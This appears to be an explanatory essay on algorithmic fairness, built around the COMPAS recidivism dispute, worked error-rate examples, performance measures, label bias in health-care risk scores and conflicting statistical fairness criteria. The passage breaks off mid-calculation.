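# Fairness and predictive performance in algorithmic decision-making

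## Scores, decisions and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic fairness is the study, in computer science, philosophy and law, of when it is fair to use an algorithm to judge people. Banks use such algorithms to decide on loans, courts to decide on bail, employers to screen applicants, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Most of these algorithms make predictions. A developer uses the records of past borrowers or defendants to build a formula that estimates what a new one will do. Predictive performance is how well the estimates match what then happens. Fairness is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the word has its ordinary meaning in this field, not a special technical one. Philosophers already disagreed about what fairness in the ordinary sense is.

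### The parts of a decision

A decision that relies on an algorithm has several parts, and people who argue about its fairness often have different parts in mind. All of these parts are present in decisions that use COMPAS, a tool that many American courts and prison systems have used to estimate a person's risk of committing further crimes.

According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the company Northpointe derived its COMPAS scores from 137 questions. Defendants answered these themselves, or officials filled in the answers from criminal records. The questions do not include race, but they cover topics such as past offences, whether a parent ever went to jail, and how often the person got into fights at school.

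The target is what the algorithm is meant to predict, here reoffending. No county records every offence, so anyone who builds or checks such a tool needs a label, a recorded outcome used in place of the target. The usual label is a new arrest within two years, which is not the same as a new offence.

The algorithm computes a score from the data. Researchers usually treat the score as a number between 0 and 1 and read it as the estimated probability that the person has the property. COMPAS uses a cruder score from 1 to 10, which ranks a defendant against a reference group. A threshold then turns the score into a yes-or-no prediction. Everyone above the threshold is flagged, meaning predicted to have the property. Northpointe called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, so the threshold can be set either between low and medium or between medium and high.

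The last step is the action a judge takes. In Broward County, Florida, judges used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release people before trial, while in Wisconsin judges also received the scores at sentencing.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) distinguishes predictions from the decisions people base on them. He argues that a predictive algorithm might be perfectly fair even if people put its predictions to unfair or nefarious uses, and that one algorithm may have several uses, or none. The case of Paul Zilly, which ProPublica reported, shows why the distinction matters. Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing a COMPAS score that put Zilly at high risk of future violence, the judge rejected the agreement and imposed two years in state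 prison. On appeal, one of the tool's creators, Tim Brennan, testified that it was not designed for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months. Even an exact estimate of Zilly's risk would not settle whether a court may lock someone up for longer because of what people with similar questionnaire answers went on to do.

Some philosophers resist separating scores from decisions so cleanly, because the severity of a tool's errors is hard to judge without knowing their consequences. Wrongly flagging someone is serious if it sends them to jail, but it might do no harm if it leads to an offer of drug treatment. That seems right about severity, but whether the fault lies in the score or the decision still matters because the remedies differ. A developer can repair a bad estimate, but only the court can stop using a good one for the wrong purpose.

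### Four ways to count the same errors

In a hypothetical example, a court uses a tool to predict rearrest in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, the police would rearrest 500 people if the court released everyone. The tool flags 500 people in this group, 400 of them correctly.

| Group A | Rearrest | No rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
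| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In group B the police would rearrest only 200. The tool flags 200 people, 160 of them rightly.

| Group B | Rearrest | No rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four measures can be calculated from these tables. The base rate is the share of a group that has the property. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the tool flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the tool does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the property.

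| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |

The tool performs equally well for both groups on two of the measures. A judge can trust a flag equally in either group, and the tool fails to flag the same share of people who would be arrested again. But someone who would not be arrested again has a one in five chance of being wrongly flagged in group A, compared with one in twenty in group B.

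The gap arises even though one flag in five is wrong in each group. More people in group A would be rearrested, so the tool flags more people there and makes more mistakes. Group A also has fewer people who would not be rearrested (500, compared with 800 in group B), so the mistakes affect a larger share of them.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the property who are flagged. It is easily confused with the share of flagged people who don't have the property. The 100 wrong flags in group A give a false positive rate of 20%, and the 40 in group B give a rate of 5%. But wrong flags make up 20% of the people flagged in each group, so anyone who divides by the number flagged will conclude that the two groups fare alike.

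### The accusation and the replies

The dispute that made these measures famous began in May 2016, when the non-profit news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black people. Its article opened with two petty thefts in Broward County. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

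Two cases prove little about a tool that had scored thousands of people, so the reporters also analyzed a larger set of scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They checked a sample of 400 and found that just under 4% of the matches were wrong. To compute error rates, they took the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up and counted every medium or high score as a flag. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, with base rates calculated from the same counts.

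| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly flagged. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who was arrested again, was far more common among white defendants. ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants who were alike in prior crimes, age, sex and later reoffending. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score.

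Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. In its public statement, *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It based its defence on the last row of the table, arguing that a flag was about as reliable for one race as for the other and that the tool's overall accuracy was similar for both. It also accused the reporters of neglecting the base rates.

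Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, independently reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They used ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants to compare rearrest rates at each risk level. Among defendants rated low risk, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. In their regressions, the relationship between scores and arrests did not differ significantly by race, and they concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for either race. The gap was widest among low-risk defendants, at six points, but Black defendants had the higher rate, which is the opposite of what one would expect if COMPAS exaggerated their risk.

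Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the general COMPAS scales on people awaiting trial, when the scales were designed for people on probation or parole. But Broward County used the scores mainly for decisions about pretrial release, so if the objection is sound, it applies to the county at least as much as to the journalists.

Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's threshold. COMPAS has three levels of risk, and they argued that ProPublica had raised the false positive rates by combining medium with high. When they counted only high scores as flags, the rates fell from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. This narrowed the gap from 20 percentage points to 9 but increased the relative disparity. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out that, among defendants without a new arrest, Black defendants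 went from being about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged to about three times as likely.

ProPublica made its own mistake in that response when it interpreted likelihood ratios. These ratios show how much a higher score multiplies a group's starting odds of a new arrest, and they were 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. The reporters inferred that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. That does not follow, because the two groups start from different odds. ProPublica's own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores.

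Both sides had calculated correctly on the central point, though. ProPublica counted how many of the people with no new arrest had been flagged, while Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people had a new arrest. As the made-up groups A and B showed, a tool can do equally well for both groups on Northpointe's measure and very unequally on ProPublica's. Within months, computer scientists had proved that a tool cannot equalise both measures when base rates differ, except in special cases.

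*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how earlier researchers on school and employment tests proposed several of the same criteria after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971, Richard Darlington proved that two leading criteria were incompatible unless the test predicted perfectly or the groups did not differ in the outcome it predicted. The work declined after 1976 without agreement on which criterion to use, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) still describes the debate as unresolved.

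### Worse than others, or worse than one is due

ProPublica and its critics both assumed that looking for unfairness meant comparing one race with another. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out in the 1970s that complaints of injustice come in two forms, and only one of them needs a comparison.

A complaint is comparative when what a person is due depends on how others fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of sharing a pie, where the size of the slice John should get depends on who else has a claim to it. If someone has already promised John the whole pie, what he is due no longer depends on the others, and a complaint that he did not get it is non-comparative. Someone in group A who would have stayed out of trouble makes a comparative complaint if they object that people like them in group B run a quarter of the risk of a wrong flag. The same person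 can also object to facing detention on a mistaken prediction at all, which is a non-comparative complaint because it would stand even if group B did not exist.

A risk score can correspond to the same reoffending rate in every racial group and still overstate that rate. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, imagines a tool that gives some people a risk score of 0.8 when only half of them, in every racial group, go on to reoffend. The tool overstates risk equally across the groups, so none can object that it is treated worse than another, but everyone with that score can still object that it makes them look more dangerous than they are.

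Making some people worse off can also remove a comparative complaint. Suppose the court in the made-up example responded to its unequal false positive rates by having the tool flag another 120 people in group B whom the police would not rearrest. Group B's false positive rate would rise from 5% to 20%, matching group A's. Nobody in group A would be better off, and 120 more people in group B would face detention. A flag would also no longer mean the same thing in both groups, because only half of the flags in group B would be correct. Anyone who thinks fairness requires equal error rates has to explain what is wrong with this remedy, and the natural explanation is the non-comparative one that those 120 people were owed better treatment, however group A was treated.

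The two kinds of justice sometimes conflict. If several candidates equally deserve an academic honour but there are too few honours for all of them, rewarding only some is unjust to the rest by comparison, while rewarding none gives every candidate less than they deserve.

Nearly all formal measures of algorithmic fairness are comparative, as Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) observe in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, so they cannot detect a wrong that affects everyone equally. They also compare only groups chosen in advance, usually protected groups such as races or sexes, but a person may fairly compare themselves with someone outside those categories.

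Some writers would reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints and call the others matters of justice. American constitutional law has a similar division between equal protection and due process. A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's high COMPAS score before sentencing him to eight and a half years, and Loomis brought a due process challenge. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so defendants had little means of contesting their scores, and equal error rates for Black and white defendants would not have solved that problem.

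## Predictive performance and what it leaves out

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about which errors to compare between races. Neither comparison shows whether COMPAS predicts well enough to be worth using. Researchers measure this in several ways, each of which can make a poor tool look good.

### Five measures

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right. In the made-up court, the tool is correct for 800 of the 1,000 people in group A and 920 of the 1,000 in group B, so its accuracy is 80% in group A and 92% in group B. The police would rearrest only 200 people in group B, so a court that flagged nobody would already be right 80% of the time. In group A, flagging nobody would be right only half the time, so the tool improves accuracy more there, by 30 percentage points compared with 12 in group B.

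ProPublica's counts give COMPAS an accuracy of 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 49% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants, so the tool improved accuracy for white defendants by only about six percentage points.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. To draw the curve, a researcher plots the share of people with the property whom the tool flags against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. If the court's tool gives only two scores, high and low, its AUC is 0.80 in group A and 0.875 in group B. However, the AUC depends only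 on the order of the scores. A developer could halve every score, so that people with a real risk of 80% received a 0.4, and the AUC would stay the same.

Overall calibration tests the scores themselves. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) defines it as the requirement that, among all the people with a score of s, a share s have the property. Suppose the tool gives 0.8 to everyone it flags and 0.11 to everyone else. The police would rearrest 140 of the 1,300 unflagged people, about 11%, so the scores pass. But the true rate among unflagged people is 20% in group A and 5% in group B, a difference that only a test of calibration within groups would reveal. The police would rearrest 700 of the 2,000 people overall, so a tool that gave everyone 0.35 would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone decide whom to release.

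The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for people with the property and 0 for everyone else. Lower is better. Suppose a tool cannot tell the members of some set of people apart and gives all of them the score s, while a share p of them have the property. Their average squared gap is:

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the penalty for a wrong score, and it disappears when s equals p. The second depends on how mixed the set is, and it shrinks only if the tool finds information that separates the riskier people from the safer ones. The Brier score therefore improves with both calibration and discrimination between people, but it is hard to compare across groups. If the tool gives unflagged people a score of 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B, its Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.07. Achieving 0.16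 in group A requires telling riskier people from safer ones, whereas in group B a tool could get the same result by giving everyone the base rate of 0.2.

Expected cost is the only one of the five measures that accounts for how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the court thinks that detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble (a false alarm) is four times as bad as releasing someone whom the police then rearrest (a miss). If a miss counts as 1, the tool's errors add up to 100 × 4 + 100 = 500 in group A and 40 × 4 + 40 = 200 in group B. Flagging nobody would give the same totals, with 500 misses in group A and 200 in group B, so for this court a tool with 92% accuracy is no better than flagging nobody. If false alarms were five times as bad as misses, using the tool would be worse.

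| Measure | A, with tool | A, without | B, with tool | B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 92% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Expected cost at four to one | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |

"Without" means that the court flags nobody or, for the Brier score, gives everyone their group's base rate.

Expected cost is incomplete too, because a total does not show who is harmed. False alarms harm defendants, while many misses harm the victims of later crimes. Someone also has to decide what cost to assign to each type of error.

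### From costs to a threshold

Once the court has chosen its costs, the best threshold follows. Take a person with a score of s, and assume the scores are calibrated and correct decisions cost nothing. If the court flags this person, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − s, so the expected cost is (1 − s) × cost(FP), where FP stands for a false positive. If it does not flag them, the expected cost is s × cost(FN), where FN stands for a false negative. Flagging is cheaper when:

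(1 − s) × cost(FP) < s × cost(FN)

Rearranging gives the rule:

flag when s > cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN))

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and if a miss is four times as bad, it falls to 0.2. The court above gained nothing from its tool because exactly 80% of the people it flagged would be rearrested, which puts them right on the 0.8 threshold.

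The rule assumes that an error is equally harmful whoever it affects, and that the court can flag as many people as it likes. The second assumption fails for a clinic with 50 places, which has to take the 50 people with the highest scores, however many the rule would flag.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science debated the consequences of error long before computers were used to score defendants. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. From this reasoning, known as the argument from inductive risk,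 Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of doing science.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) that nobody can call a machine-learning program accurate enough without considering what its mistakes will do. A program that recognises human shapes with 70% accuracy would be annoying but acceptable for switching on office lights, and disastrous in a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians. Johnson finds the same kind of reasoning on both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Critics stress the harm of wrongly flagging Black defendants, and defenders stress the harm of leaving decisions to unaided judges.

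*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956) gives the best-known reply: scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. COMPAS seems to fit that division of labour. Johnson notes that Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the tool a role in the first of five steps, assessment, and leaves interpretation and planning to officials. The threshold formula also separates the score from the costs.

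Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which could also be wrong and do damage. Defenders of Jeffrey answer that a probability only expresses a degree of confidence, so there is no act of acceptance to justify. Johnson leaves this dispute open, but argues that retreating to probabilities would protect very little, because most programs in use go on to classify people and judges tend to treat the scores as authoritative.

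The argument is still open. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (2021), argues that Rudner's later defenders have not refuted Jeffrey, nor Isaac Levi's objection that value judgments are required only for decisions about how to act, not for decisions about what to believe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees that Rudner's original argument was faulty but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, since they have to put their results into a form that others can use. Northpointe's labels of low, medium and high risk look like an example, as the company had to decide where "high" begins. Uygun Tunc and Tunc, in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), raise a difficulty for Rudner's side, arguing that a standard of evidence based on social values is open to the same charge of arbitrariness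 as one based on evidence alone.

Before there is any score to report, a developer has to choose a loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error while the program learns. In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg argues against Johnson that accuracy is a genuine aim of inquiry and does not reduce to social values, but concedes that evidence does not determine how to measure it. The designers of an early program for reading handwritten digits used squared error partly for the practical, rather than ethical, reason that their training method could not work with a simple count of mistakes.

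Jeffrey's reply seems right about a single calibrated score, but it does not work for the claim that a tool performs well. Suppose that for the same 1,000 people, one tool produces 50 false alarms and 150 misses, and another produces 150 false alarms and 50 misses. Both are 80% accurate. If false alarms are four times as bad as misses, the tools' weighted error totals are 350 and 650. If misses are four times as bad, the totals are reversed. Anyone who calls one of these tools better has taken a position on how bad each kind of error is, whether or not they say so.

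### Good performance on the wrong label

All five measures compare scores with labels. If the label is a bad substitute for the target, a tool can do well on all of them and still select the wrong people.

American hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found racial bias in such scores at a large academic hospital, using the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

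The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were fair by one common standard, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The disparity arose because the algorithm was trained to predict spending, and among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport,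 jobs and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the clinic. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new algorithms in the same way but on different labels, and tested them on patients left out of the training. The table shows how much of each total came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

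| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models seem to predict about equally well, but the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell by 84%.

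The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less, the count may understate their needs. The programme is also meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest.

Adding a risk factor can make a tool worse at finding its real target even while it improves predictions of the label, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the health care case. Neighbourhood is a plausible example in policing, because people who live in a more heavily patrolled area are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct.

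That problem affects every tool trained on arrests. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 200 of them in the first group and 100 in the second. A perfect predictor of rearrest would predict rearrest for 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and it would score perfectly on every performance measure. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), compares prediction to a mirror: if police arrested Black people more often in the past, a prediction of arrests will project the same disparity into the future. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the bad label because health records gave them separate information about the patients. Courts have no comparable record of unreported or unsolved crimes.

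### Outcomes nobody sees

Some cases have no label. A bank learns whether people would repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants would commit crimes while awaiting trial only if it releases them.

The missing outcomes for jailed defendants would matter less if judges released people at random. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants with identical records, jails the 60 who behave alarmingly in court, and releases the other 40. The police rearrest four of those 40. A developer who has only the written records will estimate the risk for such defendants at 10%. If the police would have rearrested 30 of the 60 jailed defendants had they been released, the actual risk across all 100 is 34%.

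Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial way round this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases to predict whether defendants would miss their court dates, the risk that judges had to consider under state law. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, then used the algorithm to select the riskiest for detention until the jail rate matched that of stricter judges. They knew which of these people had missed court dates, so they could compare the algorithm's choices with those of the stricter judges, and the algorithm did better. In a wider simulation, it could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more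 missed dates. These figures depend on assumptions about people whom no judge released.

### One person's score

Even with the right label and complete data, it is unclear what would make one person's score of 0.7 correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts predictions with tools that detect a present fact. When a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner, the result is either right or wrong. A prediction that someone has a 70% chance of reoffending can be accurate in the sense that seven in ten people with that score reoffend, even if this person does not.

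Whether a person reoffends does not show whether their risk score of 0.7 was correct, because 0.7 is compatible with either outcome. One could say that the score is correct if 70% of people like them reoffend, but a person resembles many different sets of people, whose rates differ (philosophers call this the reference class problem). Perhaps 0.7 is a real chance in the world, independent of what anyone knows. But if everything a person does has sufficient prior causes, the only such chances are 0 and 1. The remaining option is that 0.7 is the confidence that the evidence supports, which makes the score relative to that evidence. Philosophers have not agreed on a purely objective way to get from evidence to a number.

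Performance measures evaluate scores in aggregate. They can show that a tool's scores of 0.7 are right on average, but not that a particular defendant deserved a 0.7, which is what a defendant would want to know.

### How predictable people are

The evidence suggests that future behaviour is not highly predictable. If it were, good tools would give almost everyone a score close to 0 or 1, and the puzzle about 0.7 would rarely arise.

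*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on a competition among researchers to predict how children and their families would fare. The data came from a study of 4,242 American families and contained 12,942 variables, collected between the child's birth and age nine. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions of six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers scored each entry by how much it reduced squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best entries achieved reductions of about 20% for grades and hardship and about 5% for the other four outcomes, barely beating a simple model with four variables. By the same measure, the tool in the made-up court achieves 36% in group A and 56% in group B, which seems optimistic given these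 results.

A larger sample or better variables might improve these results. For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to see what the models had missed. Some of the error came from limited data, but some came from events that no algorithm could have learned from, because no survey had recorded them or they had not yet happened when the predictions were made.

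Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use these limits in *Against Predictive Optimization* as part of a broader case against using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them on that basis. They argue that the same failures, including poor labels and weak predictions, recur so often that developers should have to show why such a tool is legitimate before anyone uses it. Narayanan, a co-author, goes further in a later essay, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), where he argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a loose connection to what happens to people.

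I would not conclude from this that weak predictions are useless.

A tool that predicts poorly for individuals can still find where need is concentrated. In the health care study, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs accounted for 16.5% of all spending. However, in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied long-term unemployment in Germany and found that increasing the number of people an agency can help often does more good than improving its predictions.

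### Algorithms against people

A court that gives up its algorithm still has to decide whom to release, so the algorithm's accuracy should be compared with that of human judgment. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online, who read short descriptions of Broward County defendants and predicted who would be arrested again. The average participant was right 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%. Pooling the answers of 20 participants per defendant raised the human figure to 67%. A formula that used only age and number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

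Unlike judges, the participants learned after each case whether they had been right. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and found that people did worse without this feedback. The gap between people and COMPAS was especially wide for violent crime, where COMPAS was right nearly 90% of the time and people about 60%. But only about one defendant in nine was arrested for a violent crime, so predicting that nobody would be would also have been right nearly 90% of the time. Much of the gap reflects people's tendency to overpredict rare events.

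Studies of real judges have produced conflicting results. In the New York simulation, the algorithm did much better than the judges. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received a pretrial risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not make their decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them less accurate. The tools were very different, which may explain part of the conflict. The New York researchers trained theirs on a large set of local cases, whereas Dane County used a simple checklist designed for national use.

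Judges also differ in how well they override algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail cases in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better.

The doctors in the health care study corrected a little of the algorithm's bias, but a better label would have corrected far more. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Using chronic conditions as the label, and choosing the patients predicted to have the most, would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

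## Statistical criteria of group fairness and why they conflict

Statistical criteria of group fairness require some measure of a tool's performance to be equal across groups. Most fall into three families. Equal selection rates require the tool to flag the same proportion of each group. Equal error rates require that, among people with the same outcome, the tool makes mistakes equally often in each group. Calibration requires a given score or flag to imply the same probability of the outcome in each group.

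### Three families of criteria

Equal selection rates require a tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

The vertical bar means "among", so the left side is the share of group A whom the tool flags. The criterion is most attractive where a flag brings a benefit, such as a job or a university place, because each group then receives benefits in proportion to its size. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, accepts it for hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The tool in the made-up court fails the criterion because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. A perfect predictor would also fail, because it would flag exactly the people whom the police would rearrest, who are also 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Hedden notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic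 Fairness* that many writers reject the criterion for this reason.

Equal error rates, also known as equalized odds or separation, require two things:

P(flag | no rearrest, A) = P(flag | no rearrest, B)

P(no flag | rearrest, A) = P(no flag | rearrest, B)

The rationale is that people who go on to behave alike should be equally likely to be flagged, whatever their group. The court's tool meets the second requirement but fails the first. For scores, the corresponding criterion is that people who are rearrested should have the same average score in both groups, and that the same should hold for people who are not rearrested. Researchers call these conditions balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class, respectively.

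Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found that writers use "equalized odds" for three different conditions. The first compares the groups' average scores, and the second compares their error rates at a chosen threshold. The third and strictest requires each score to be equally common in both groups among people with the same outcome. It implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

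Calibration within groups requires a score to match the actual rate in every group:

P(rearrest | score s, A) = P(rearrest | score s, B) = s

If this fails, two people with the same score have different chances of rearrest depending on their group, and a judge who notices has a reason to treat them differently. The court's tool passes if it gives flagged people a score of 0.8 in both groups, and gives everyone else 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. A weaker version drops the "= s" and allows a score to be wrong as long as it is equally wrong for both groups. Stewart calls this version predictive equity, while Chouldechova calls it calibration.

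Equal positive predictive value applies the same thought to flags:

P(rearrest | flag, A) = P(rearrest | flag, B)

The court's tool meets this criterion, at 80% in both groups. The criterion resembles calibration, but calibration does not guarantee it. Suppose that everyone above the threshold has a calibrated score of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. A flag is then right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second.

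Hedden lists eleven criteria, most of which belong to one of these families. The table applies all eleven to the made-up court, using the calibrated scores.

| What must match | Group A | Group B | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | holds | holds | calibration |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | calibration |
| Share of unflagged people with no rearrest | 80% | 95% | calibration |
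| Average score, people with a rearrest | 0.68 | 0.65 | error rates |
| Average score, people without one | 0.32 | 0.09 | error rates |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | error rates |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | error rates |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 1 | 0.25 | related to error rates |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 8% | overall accuracy |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | selection rates |
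| Number flagged ÷ number with a rearrest | 1 | 1 | selection rates, adjusted for base rates |

The tool meets four of the eleven criteria. More development would not make it meet most of the other seven, because the arithmetic makes that impossible.

### How the base rate ties the measures together

Chouldechova's paper contains a short equation that links the four measures at issue between ProPublica and Northpointe. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The police would rearrest pN of them, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of these, where FNR is the false negative rate. That gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one; at 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with no rearrest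 gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the made-up court, this gives:

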